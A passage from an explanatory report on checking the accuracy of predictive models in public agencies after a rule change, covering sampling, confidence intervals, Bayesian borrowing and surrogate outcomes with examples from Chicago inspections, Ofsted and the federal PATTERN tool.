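Every method in this section fails when the outcome is redefined, because the applications can look exactly as they did before. Suppose a new definition, like the county's new forms, raises the share of wrong payments to 27%, while the mix of applicants stays the same. Importance weighting gives every old case a weight of 1 and returns the old base rate of 16%. The model flags 20% of applications, as before, so the label-shift formula also returns 16%. A search for sparse joint shift detects no change in the features and so reports no change in anything else. Relabeling the old cases under the new definition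 before reweighting them avoids this problem.

### Faulty data that looks like new applicants

New rules usually bring new forms and software, which can break the data a model receives. If the county's new form stores wages in a field that the model doesn't read, the model may receive a wage of zero for thousands of people with jobs. Importance weighting would then treat them as people without wages and give extra weight to earlier applicants who really had none.

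Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how large this mistake can be. They studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured it by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flagged customers who do cancel. When customers actually used the service less, the importance-weighted estimate of the score was off by 0.01. When a simulated software fault recorded zero activity for half of the customers, the estimate was off by 0.16, while an estimate that assumed nothing had changed would have been off by 0.09.

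Their remedy is to reproduce the fault on old cases whose labels are known. The county would delete the wages from the same share of its old audited applications, run the model on them and compare its predictions with the labels. It would then reweight those applications to match the new ones, using only features that the fault hadn't affected, such as rent and household size.

Leest and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of real data with simulated faults. When data was missing for the music service, their method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for models that predict loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score than their method did when data was missing.

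The method can also show which fault to repair first. In a 12-week simulation with the music service, a failure to load customer profiles affected many records but barely hurt the predictions, while a later error in currency units hurt them far more. An alarm based only on how much the features have changed would not show this difference.

In the same simulation, where labels arrived after 37 days, the estimate missed a sudden, large drop in the model's performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults didn't cause the drop. Nobody has established what did, but a change in behaviour that the features didn't record would have this effect. The researchers had also told their method which faults were present in the main tests, whereas an agency would have to find them itself. The researchers leave changes in how the outcome is defined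 to future work.

### No test on a real rule change

None of these studies tested its method on a real rule change. Amoukou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues came closest, with comparisons across states and years. Rules may well have differed between some of those states and years, but neither study separates the effect of rules from that of other differences. Ulichney and Coston moved a model between hospitals, Leest and colleagues introduced faults deliberately, and both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used images.

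A researcher could use Chicago's public inspection records to properly test methods that estimate a model's accuracy from the features alone. They could fit a version of the city's model without the inspector groups, hide the result of every inspection after July 2018, and use each method to estimate the model's accuracy on those inspections. Comparing the estimates with the hidden results would then show how far off each method was. The test would be worth running twice, once with the old labels as they stand and once after relabelling the old inspections under the new code.

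## How much can a few new outcomes establish?

### 258 violations or 40

Chicago's 2014 test gives a sense of how many labels an agency needs. The City of Chicago reported that the model's ranking put 69% of the 258 critical violations in the first half of the inspections, compared with 55% in the inspectors' usual order. If the city repeated the test under its new food code and the model's share fell to about 55%, the ranking would no longer be worth using.

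A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a share p̂ observed in n cases is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

With 258 violations, the 69% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With 40 violations, which the city would expect from roughly 250 inspections, the margin is about 14 points. The range would then run from 55% to 83%, so the city couldn't tell whether the model was still helping. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of violations, so halving it takes four times as many.

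Even this is too optimistic, because the 55% is also an estimate. The city needs to know the difference between the two orders, which was 14 points. Both orders contain the same violations, so the margin of error depends on how many fall in the first half of one order and the second half of the other, and the published totals don't show that. If the two orders were unrelated, the difference would be uncertain by about 8 points with 258 violations and 21 points with 40. The city would need about 176 violations, or 1,100 inspections, for an 80% chance of detecting a real 14-point advantage.

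At their 2014 pace, Chicago's inspectors would make 1,100 visits in about six weeks. So the city could have retested its ranking in the summer of 2018, though only on first inspections, where inspectors weren't yet citing breaches of the new requirements. A city with a tenth as many inspections would need about 14 months.

### When the textbook formula fails

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval relies on averages following a bell curve, which they do in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked how well it works for small tests of language models. They simulated thousands of tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

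The formula does much worse when nearly all results agree. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model is perfect. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had already found the formula's reliability erratic and warned that textbook advice on when it is safe to use can't be trusted. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, along with some Bayesian alternatives.

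The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval is close to the share an agency would get by adding two successes and two failures to its results.

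The county can use this to interpret the audit of 30 low-scoring applications. The audit would help it tell World A from World B because wrong payments make up 10% of such applications in World A and 31% in World B.

| Wrong payments found in 30 | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 6 | 5.7% to 34.3% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
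| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |

Finding three wrong payments in the 30 audits would rule out World B, and finding nine would rule out World A. Five or six would be compatible with both, but the chance of that result is about 15% in World A and 11% in World B. Thirty audits would probably settle this question because the two rates are so far apart.

An audit that finds no errors is easy to overrate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). An agency that finds no errors in 60 cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. Sixty cases are too few to rule out rare problems. If one application in 200 contains a forged lease, 60 randomly chosen files have a 74% chance of containing none. It would take about 600 clean files to show with 95% confidence that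 the rate was below one in 200.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose 60 files come from six caseworkers, ten each, and some caseworkers make more mistakes than others. A tenth file from the same caseworker adds less information than a file from someone new. The sample gives roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent files, where m is the number of files per caseworker and ρ is the correlation between two files from the same caseworker. With a correlation of 0.1, the 60 files are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for clustering gave unreliable intervals in small samples, so it is better to draw the files from as many caseworkers as possible.

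### Smaller groups

An overall figure can hide a failure in one part of a city. Earlier simulations suggested that Chicago's model would have delayed the discovery of violations in some of the city's nine regions. But 258 violations average only about 29 per region, so if the ranking put 69% of a region's violations in the first half, that share would be uncertain by 17 points either way. With forty violations, each region would have four or five on average. If the ranking put three of a region's four violations in the first half, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 95%.

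Looking at many groups also produces false alarms. If the city calculates a separate 95% interval for each of nine regions, and the regions are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Checking the same figure every week causes a similar problem. An agency also needs about four times as many cases to measure the difference between two equal halves of a sample as precisely as it measures the overall rate.

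Common performance measures also depend on small groups. If the county audits 100 applications at random, it will find about 16 wrong payments. Sensitivity, the share of wrong payments that have the higher score, depends only on those 16. If 8 of them have the higher score, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. An AUC of 0.68 would have a margin of error of about 0.13, so the audit would barely be enough to show that the model still ranked applications better than chance.

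### Which cases to check

The safest choice is a random sample drawn without regard to the model's score. The agency can use it to estimate the base rate, calibration, sensitivity and anything else it later wants to know, without assuming anything about what the rule change did. But most of the files will have no errors. If the county used all 200 of its monthly rechecks this way, it would learn the base rate to within about 5 percentage points but find only 32 wrong payments, compared with the 80 it finds by rechecking high-scoring files. Another 48 wrong payments would go out uncorrected each month, and many applicants who had done nothing wrong would have to send in documents and wait.

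Stratified sampling costs less. The county divides applications by score, draws a random sample from each group and weights each group's result by its share of all applications:

base rate = 0.2 × (error rate among high scorers) + 0.8 × (error rate among low scorers)

Suppose staff recheck 150 high-scoring applications and 50 low-scoring ones. They find about 60 wrong payments in the first group and 5 in the second, so only 15 more wrong payments than usual go out uncorrected. The unweighted error rate in the 200 files is 32.5%, about double the true rate, but the weighted rate is the correct 16%, with a margin of about 7 points.

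Checking those 50 low-scoring files would have caught the concept shift that the county's routine rechecks missed. The share of low scorers with wrong payments rose from 10% to 30% after the forms changed. Finding 15 wrong payments in 50 files gives a range of 19% to 44% for the true rate, which excludes the old rate. The swap would also find more wrong payments overall, because staff would find 15 among the low scorers and miss only 7 or 8 among the high scorers.

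To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the agency should sample more files from groups that are large or have an error rate close to 50%. At first, it has to guess those rates from results under the old rules. A bad guess widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate.

Stratifying also helps with small groups. If 5% of applicants have a disabled household member, a random sample of 200 includes about 10 of them, and an error rate of 16% among them has a margin of error of about 23 points. Sampling 50 from this group and 150 from everyone else reduces that margin to about 10 points and increases the overall margin by only about half a point.

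### Looking for the model's mistakes

Active testing concentrates the checks on cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, then corrects for that choice. Suppose the county wants to know how often its threshold sorts an application incorrectly. Under the old rules, this happened to 60% of high scorers, whose payments were right after all, and 10% of low scorers, for an overall rate of 20%. The county splits 100 checks equally between the two groups and finds about 30 mistakes among the high scorers and 5 among the low scorers. The raw rate of 35% is too high because the high scorers are overrepresented. The correction divides each result by the file's chance of selection:

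estimated error = (1/n) Σ errorᵢ / (N × qᵢ)

N is the number of applications and qᵢ is the chance of picking file i on each draw. High-scoring files get a weight of 0.4 and low-scoring ones 1.6, so the estimate is (30 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.6) / 100, or 20%. The estimate is unbiased because a file with twice the chance of being picked is drawn twice as often on average but counts half as much.

With two scores, this is almost the same as stratified sampling. Active testing is more useful when a model gives many different scores and staff can update the selection after every result. They also won't check the same file twice, so the chances change as the pile shrinks. If staff plan M checks and pick the mth file with chance qₘ from those still left, its result gets this weight:

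vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

The estimate is the average of the weighted results. When every remaining file has the same chance of being selected, each weight is 1 and the method is simple random sampling.

After a rule change, it is risky to select files based on where the model used to make mistakes. Suppose the county takes 90 of its 100 checks from high scorers because they accounted for most of the earlier mistakes. Each of the 10 low-scoring files then has a weight of 8, so one more or one fewer mistake among them moves the estimate by 8 percentage points. If the new rule has made mistakes common among low scorers, the estimate is still unbiased but varies far too much to be usable. It would be wise to reserve part of the budget for purely random checks.

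Active testing also takes more organisation than the other methods. Staff must record each file's chance of selection before they open it, and if they update the selection along the way, they have to wait for results. The resulting sample suits the question it was designed for and may be poor for others.

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) compared three ways of deciding when to collect labels as cases arrive, using eight data streams that included spam emails and Australian weather records. The first collects labels at fixed intervals, and the second collects them only when the features look unusual. The third, the paper's own method, collects more labels when the features look unusual but also limits how long it can go without one. It gave the best overall balance between the number of labels and the accuracy of the estimates. Waiting for unusual features usually worked better than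 fixed intervals but sometimes worked much worse, and it would never respond to a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between features and labels changes but the features look the same.

Their theoretical guarantees assume gradual change, but a new law takes effect overnight. However, an agency knows the date in advance, so it can schedule a batch of checks for the first week instead of waiting for an alarm.

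### Combining a few checks with many predictions

A language model might read all 1,000 of the county's new applications in an afternoon and judge each one under the new rules. Its verdicts will contain mistakes, but auditors can measure those mistakes on a small sample and correct for them. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in 2023 that closely resembles the "difference estimator" long used in surveys. If f is the prediction, N the number of all new applications and n the number of audited ones, the estimated base rate is:

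(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers all the applications and the second covers only the audited ones. Suppose the language model flags 153 of the 1,000 applications. Auditors check 100 at random and find 21 wrong payments, while the model flagged 20 of those 100. The estimate is 15.3% + (21% − 20%), or 16.3%. The auditors' results alone would have given 21%, but the model flagged 20% of their sample and only 15.3% of all the applications, so the sample happened to include a larger share of suspicious applications than the month as a whole.

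The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are very inaccurate. Averaged over repeated random samples, the mean prediction among audited applications equals the mean among all applications, so the predictions cancel out and leave the true rate. If the language model had flagged every application, the estimate would be 100% + (21% − 100%), which is the auditors' 21%.

This works only if the audited applications are a random sample. Suppose the county instead applied the formula to its routine rechecks after it changed the forms, using its old model's scores as the predictions. The scores averaged 16% across all applications. Among the applications staff rechecked, the scores averaged 40%, but staff found wrong payments in only 15%. The estimate would be 16% + (15% − 40%), or −9%, which is impossible for a rate. The method also treats the auditors' verdicts as the truth, so the auditors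 should reach their verdicts without seeing the language model's answers.

How much the predictions help depends on how closely they follow the outcomes:

| Predictions used with 100 random audits | Number of ordinary audits giving the same precision |
|---|---|
| Language model that catches 80% of wrong payments and flags 3% of right ones | 192 |
| The county's scores under the old rules | 111 |
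| The county's scores after the forms changed | 87 |

The last row shows that bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than using the audits alone. A later version of the method avoids most of this risk by multiplying the predictions in both sums by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. With plenty of unaudited applications, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 64%. The county's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 under the old rules, and a correlation that low reduces the variance by 11%.

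But the county has to estimate λ from the same few audits, which adds error. If the predictions and outcomes follow bell curves and the supply of unaudited applications is unlimited, the adjusted method beats the audits alone only when the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 audits and 0.33 for 11, so the county's scores would not help with 11 audits. The threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no outcomes. With 11 audits and a base rate of 16%, there is also a 15% chance of finding no wrong payments, which would leave the county unable to estimate λ from the audits.

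### Trying a rule before it starts

An agency can get its first outcomes before the start date by running a pilot, in which staff apply the new rules to real cases. The county could send its new form to 100 randomly chosen applicants a month early while still paying them under the old rules. Unlike old files, the new forms would include the facts about overtime that the county now needs. If auditors found errors in 20 of the 100, the county would expect an error rate between 13% and 29%. But applicants may fill in a practice form less carefully than one that determines their rent support.

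England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, piloted its new inspection framework in 115 schools in autumn 2025, before introducing it on 10 November (*Our renewed inspection framework*, 2025). Some headteachers worried about how inspectors would judge pupils' achievement. In response, Ofsted added "typically" to a standard that expected test results broadly in line with national averages, because very small schools and special schools may not have meaningful results. It also moved nursery school inspections to the spring and summer, because many of the children had only just started in the autumn.

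These useful corrections show why pilot results need to be used carefully as labels. Inspectors who judged achievement before the word "typically" was added were applying a slightly different standard from the final one. The pilot schools may also have been unusual, because Ofsted had said in July 2025 that they would be volunteers. It had also said that only its most senior inspectors would lead the first real inspections, and Chicago found that results can depend heavily on who does the inspecting.

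The first schools to have real inspections were volunteers too. According to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026), all 125 schools inspected between 10 and 30 November had volunteered, which made them "inherently biased" in their readiness for a visit. In *Ofsted publishes first school report cards*, Chantler-Hicks counted the grades in the first 22 reports, all on volunteers, and found that only 4 of 150 (2.7%) were below the "expected standard". By the end of April 2026, Ofsted had published reports on 921 schools, and about 16% of their grades were below that standard.

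If the 150 grades were independent, the Wilson interval would be 1% to 7%, well below 16%. But they are not independent, because a weak school tends to receive several low grades. Counted by school, 4 of the 22 volunteers (18%) had at least one low grade, with an interval of 7% to 39%. At least 30% of the 921 schools had one, since that many fell short on achievement alone. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 18% and the share among the 921 schools. The stronger reason to expect bias is that the 22 schools chose to go early, which a confidence interval does not account for.

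The larger group wasn't representative either. Ofsted inspects weaker schools more often, and 18% of the 921 had been below "good" at their last full inspection, compared with 10% of all schools in August 2024. This would make the new grades look worse than those of schools in general. Grades also vary with a school's intake. Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026) shows that 43% of schools with an above-average share of pupils eligible for free meals fell short on achievement, compared with 16% of schools with a below-average share.

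Publication delays may push the results the other way. Inspectors had made 1,803 full inspections by the end of April, but Ofsted had published only 921 reports. Ofsted's *Methodology* (2025), written for an earlier set of statistics, explains that reports on the weakest schools go through extra checks and can miss the cut-off. About 30% of the schools with published reports fell short on achievement, so the share for all 1,803 could in principle be anywhere from 15% to 64%. Many of the reports were probably missing because the inspections were recent, so the real uncertainty is much smaller.

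Ofsted records schools' previous grades and free school meals, so it could reweight the early results to match all schools on those, but it has no record of how well prepared a school was. An agency that wants usable early labels should give some of the first slots to randomly chosen cases and analyse volunteers separately.

This would matter for a risk model like the one described in Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*, last updated in July 2023. That machine-learning model estimated the chance of a "good" school falling below that grade at its next inspection. Ofsted has since withdrawn the page as out of date, so it isn't evidence that the model was still in use when the new framework began. By then, Ofsted had already stopped giving schools the overall grade the model relied on, a change it made in September 2024.

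A new model could learn to predict grades under the new framework from the first year's inspections. A model that predicts whether a school will decline would have to wait longer, because measuring decline requires two inspections of the same school under the same standards. Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* says inspectors now visit most schools about once every four years, so most schools in the first round won't have a second full inspection until about 2029 or 2030.

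## Can old outcomes or early signals stand in for missing ones?

An agency that can't wait for enough new outcomes has two substitutes. It can include results from before the rule change but give them less weight, which statisticians call borrowing. It can also use an early result to predict a late one, as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. Medical researchers developed much of the theory behind both methods because their trials are often small or slow.

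### Counting old results at a discount

Suppose a city inspects the restaurants that a model ranks highest. Under its old food code, inspectors found a serious hazard in 120 of 400 inspections, a hit rate of 30%. Under the new code, the first 40 inspections produce 6 hits, or 15%. Forty inspections are too few for a precise estimate, but pooling all 440 gives a hit rate of about 29%, which mostly reflects the old code.

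Bayesian statistics offers choices in between. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the hit rate before the new results arrive, and then updates it with those results. A power prior builds the old results into this starting point by raising their likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ P(old results | θ)^α × initial prior(θ)

Here θ is the true hit rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means that each old case counts as a fraction α of a new one. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* uses this approach with a flat initial prior, in which every rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely. The estimate is then:

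(1 + α × old hits + new hits) / (2 + α × old cases + new cases)

The flat prior acts like one extra hit and one extra miss, which is why the estimate without borrowing is 16.7% instead of 15%. The city's results look like this, with ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is right:

| Weight of each old case (α) | The 400 old cases count as | Estimated hit rate | 95% range | Probability that the true rate is above 20% |
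|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cases | 16.7% | 7% to 29% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 40 cases | 23.2% | 15% to 33% | 74% |
| 1 | 400 cases | 28.7% | 25% to 33% | Over 99.9% |

If the ranking is worth keeping only when the hit rate is above 20%, the same 40 inspections can support keeping or dropping it, depending on how much the analysis borrows from the old results. Full borrowing gives the narrowest range only because it assumes that the old results apply completely to the new code, and that range excludes the 15% that inspectors have found.

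*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data: a large old dataset can overwhelm a small new one, and the two may differ in ways that matter. Neither reason determines α, the weight the old data should get. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* suggests varying α to find the point at which the decision changes. The city's estimate passes 20% when α is only 0.035, which counts the 400 old inspections as 14. The decision therefore depends on whether the old inspections are even slightly relevant, and the city should acknowledge that its new results haven't settled it.

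It is also easy to pick a convenient discount after seeing the results. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* reanalyses two trials of interferon, a cancer drug, whose results disagreed. Giving the first trial a weight of 0.4 produced a markedly different estimate of the benefit from either ignoring that trial or counting it fully. That weight fitted the data best, but the researchers chose it after they knew about the disagreement. They say it would have been better to specify the analysis before the second trial collected any data. An agency can specify its analysis before the new rule takes effect.

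The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, gives similar advice in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It tells companies to justify the prior in advance, state how many patients the borrowed data is worth, and simulate what would happen if old and new results disagreed. It warns that in a trial on children, undiscounted results from adults could determine the trial's conclusion regardless of what happened to the children. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA asks for this kind of justification as well as permitting the methods.

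The FDA judges whether old data is relevant by checking whether the population, the outcome and the way the outcome is measured are the same, how recent the data is, and whether medical practice has changed. Data from before a new food code can fail most of these tests.

Discounting old data reduces the influence of its errors but doesn't correct them. Suppose the city relabels its old inspections and finds that 50 of the 120 hits would be legal under the new code. The old hit rate falls to 17.5%, and the estimate with α at 0.1 falls from 23.2% to 17.1%. The city should therefore relabel first, then discount to allow for differences that relabelling can't fix. If behaviour has also changed, as when a court starts sending reminders, borrowing from old data brings some of the old risk back into the estimate, a milder form of the zombie predictions that followed bail reform.

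### Letting the new results set the discount

A power prior with a fixed α borrows the same amount from old results whether or not the new results agree with them. The FDA calls this static discounting. In dynamic discounting, the analyst borrows less when the old and new results disagree.

One dynamic method is the commensurate prior. In a simple version, the analyst assumes that the new hit rate lies somewhere around the old one:

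new rate ~ Normal(old rate, σ²)

σ is the typical distance between the two rates. If σ is zero, the analyst pools all the data, and if it is very large, the old data has little effect on the estimate. For the city, the estimate is about 23% with a σ of 5 percentage points and about 17% with a σ of 15 points. The analyst puts a prior on σ and updates it with the data.

But the city has only one gap to learn from, the 15 points between 30% and 15%. Hit rates that typically move by 5 points could produce that gap with some bad luck, and so could rates that typically move by 50. The answer therefore depends heavily on the analyst's prior for σ. An agency that had kept its hit rates from before and after several earlier rule changes would have a much better basis for choosing that prior.

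A robust mixture prior combines two starting points, one based on the old results and one that is nearly or completely flat. The analyst gives the old results a weight w, which the FDA says can be read as the probability that they apply. The new results then change the weight:

new weight = w × A / (w × A + (1 − w) × B)

A is the chance of getting exactly the new results if the old data applies, and B is the chance of getting them under the flat prior. Suppose the city starts with w, the weight on the old data, at 50% and counts the old inspections fully if they apply. For 6 hits in 40, A is 1.7% and B is 2.4%, so w falls only to 42%.

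That is a surprisingly small drop. If the true hit rate were still 30%, there would be only about a 2% chance of 6 hits or fewer. But the flat prior treats every number of hits from 0 to 40 as equally likely, so it gives 6 hits little more probability than the old data does. Here is how the weight would change if the new hit rate stayed at 15% as inspections accumulated:

| New inspections | Hits | Weight on old data (starting at 50%) | Estimated hit rate |
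|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 61% | 25.0% |
| 40 | 6 | 42% | 21.7% |
| 80 | 12 | 12% | 17.3% |

After 20 inspections with three hits, the hit rate is half the old 30%, yet the weight on the old data has gone up. Three hits in 20 is still a plausible result for a 30% rate, and the old data predicts it better than the flat prior does. The method protects the city well after 80 inspections, but by then the city has less need to rely on the old data.

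A lower starting weight helps. With w at 20%, the estimate after 40 inspections would be 18.5% instead of 21.7%. People who know the new code should choose w before the inspections start, based on how much of the old code remains.

### A five-year wait for prison results

Borrowing doesn't help much when no new outcomes exist. The US federal prison system has this problem with PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend after release. It adds up points for age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and other features, then rates each person as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk.

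PATTERN's main label is whether someone is arrested or returns to federal prison within three years of release. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019. The report came out in August 2024, almost five years after the last of these releases. Nearly two of those years came after the last three-year follow-up ended in September 2022, so faster data collection and reporting could have shortened the wait without new statistical methods.

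The report gives the AUC, the measure of how well the scores rank people, after each year:

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| Men, violent reoffending | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| Women, any reoffending | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.776 |
| Women, violent reoffending | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.745 |

The first year's results would have given almost the same picture of PATTERN's ranking, and would have been available two years earlier. The estimate for violent reoffending by women was less certain, because only 102 women had been arrested for violence in that year.

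One-year results can't directly show whether the three-year probabilities are right. Among men, 28.5% reoffended within one year and 46.8% within three. The three-year rate was 10% for men at minimum risk, 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high. These averages hide differences between groups. At the same score, Black men were about 7 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Native American men were about 13 points more likely.

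### Predicting the late result from the early one

A surrogate is an early result that stands in for a late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction. They use old cases, for which both early and late results are known, to estimate the expected late outcome Y for each combination of early results S and features X:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

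This prediction is called the surrogate index. The researchers then calculate it for new cases that have only early results. In an experiment, they estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the untreated group's average index from the treated group's.

PATTERN's figures are enough to build a very simple index. The index gives a value of 100% to a man who reoffends in the first year, because he already counts as reoffending within three years. Of the men who did not reoffend in the first year, 25.6% did so in the next two. Adding risk levels makes the index more informative, because this later rate was 5% for men at minimum risk, 18% at low, 37% at medium and 51% at high. After following a new group of men for one year, the prison system could use these figures to predict the group's three-year rate.

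*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method when researchers use it to estimate the effect of a treatment:

- Unconfoundedness: treated and untreated people in the experiment are comparable, given their recorded features. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: once we know the early results and the features, knowing who got the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
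- Comparability: the relationship between early results and late outcomes is the same in the old data as in the new.

An agency often has no untreated group after a rule change, because the new rule applies to everyone. It can still use the index to predict the late outcome, but comparability must then hold between the old rules and the new ones.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment at several sites in California, where they could compare its predictions with nine years of employment records. They found that employment in the first 18 months would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real long-term outcomes, an improvement equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many people in the experiment. It was smaller because people find and lose jobs over nine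 years for many reasons unrelated to the training, and the index leaves out much of that variation.

According to the World Bank's development blog, data from people trained in Riverside worked well for predicting long-term employment in three other Californian cities. The blog suggests more caution about using Mexican records to predict the long-term effects of training in Guatemala. The difference between one place before and after a new law could be as large as the difference between two countries. The California test doesn't show how well the predictions would hold up after such a change, because all its sites belonged to one programme in one state.

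Companies have tested the method too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to estimate an intervention's effect on customers' revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue that eventually came in. But choosing which customers to target based directly on their first one to six months of revenue had no detectable benefit. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably outweighed the loss of reliability. That trade-off suits a company that can quickly reverse a bad change to its website better than it suits an agency deciding who stays in prison.

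### How a rule change can break the link

Imagine a law that requires close supervision for the first year after release. The share of men who reoffend in that year falls from 28.5% to 20%. The three-year rate depends on what happens once the supervision ends:

| Effect of supervision | Men who get through the first year but reoffend in the next two | Three-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| It only delays reoffending | 33.5% | 46.8% |
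| It prevents some first-year reoffending, and the men then have the usual later risk | 25.6% | 40.5% |
| It lowers the risk by the same proportion in all three years | 16.0% | 32.8% |

The simple index predicts 40.5% in all three cases. A cruder shortcut, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", predicts 32.8%. A company using one takes the early effect on a measure and may multiply it by a conversion factor to estimate the late effect. Here the factor is 46.8 / 28.5, or 1.64. Nobody can tell from the first year's results which prediction is right. If supervision only delays reoffending, surrogacy has failed, because men who got through the first year under supervision are more likely to reoffend later than men who got through it without supervision.

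A rule can also change the early signal without changing the late outcome. The county that pays rent support could use appeals as an early sign of underpayments that a full audit would find months later. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 applicants appeal, 30 of them correctly, and auditors later find 28 underpaid tenants among the 950 who didn't appeal, for a total of 58. Then a new rule gives tenants free help with appeals, and the number of appeals doubles because 50 people with correct payments appeal as well. The old underpayment rates for people who did and didn't appeal would predict about 87 underpaid tenants, but there are still 58. Comparability has failed because only 30% of appeals now come from underpaid tenants, down from 60%.

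Early signals can even lead to a prediction in the wrong direction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a subscription service that changes its product. Customers who were unlikely to leave start using the service much more, while those who were likely to leave use it slightly less. Average use goes up, but more customers cancel. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An agency could be misled in the same way if a new online form helped applicants who rarely made errors but confused those who often did. Looking at early results separately for each risk group would help catch the problem.

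PATTERN's long follow-up period included several changes of this kind:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The First Step Act, the law that required the tool, takes effect during the year of releases |
| January 2020 | Prisons start using PATTERN and the rules on extra time credits |
| Early 2020 | The Covid-19 pandemic begins, which may have affected early releases, policing and arrests |
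| April to May 2022 | Version 1.3 replaces the earlier version, and the attorney general changes the score cut-offs for general reoffending |

Everyone in the 2024 report had left prison before January 2020, so PATTERN scores had not affected their release dates. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, using old records and the points from version 1.3. The AUCs therefore measure how well the current version ranks people released under the old rules.

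Those rules particularly affected one feature, the number of programmes a man completes in prison. Completing 11 or more lowers his score for general reoffending by 12 points. Since 2020, a lower score can mean leaving earlier, so prisoners have a new reason to complete programmes. If less motivated people now sign up for the sake of the score, completion may be a weaker predictor of who will stay out of trouble. The results for fiscal 2019 can't show whether this has happened.

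The National Institute of Justice expected people released in fiscal 2020 to provide the first partial test of PATTERN in use, but warned that the pandemic would make the results hard to interpret. If police made fewer arrests in 2020 and then returned to normal, an index based on earlier years would predict too little reoffending over three years. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, an audit for Congress, reported that the August 2024 report was still the latest test of PATTERN in January 2026. The auditors also noted that the Justice Department could not yet report reoffending rates under the Act because too little time had passed.

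Athey and colleagues recommend checking a surrogate's assumptions against further outcomes as they arrive. The prison system could predict two-year reoffending from the first year's results, then compare the prediction with what happened. It could start with people released in fiscal 2023, the first full fiscal year in which prisons used version 1.3. Their one-year outcomes were complete by the end of September 2024 and their two-year outcomes a year later.

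## Was it the new rule, the model or the staff?

Once real outcomes arrive, an agency can see that its results have changed but not why. It may make fewer wrong payments because the new rule is simpler, the model finds more errors or staff have become more careful. The county that pays rent support needs to know which, since it could drop its model if the new rule alone explains the improvement.

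### Comparing dates and places

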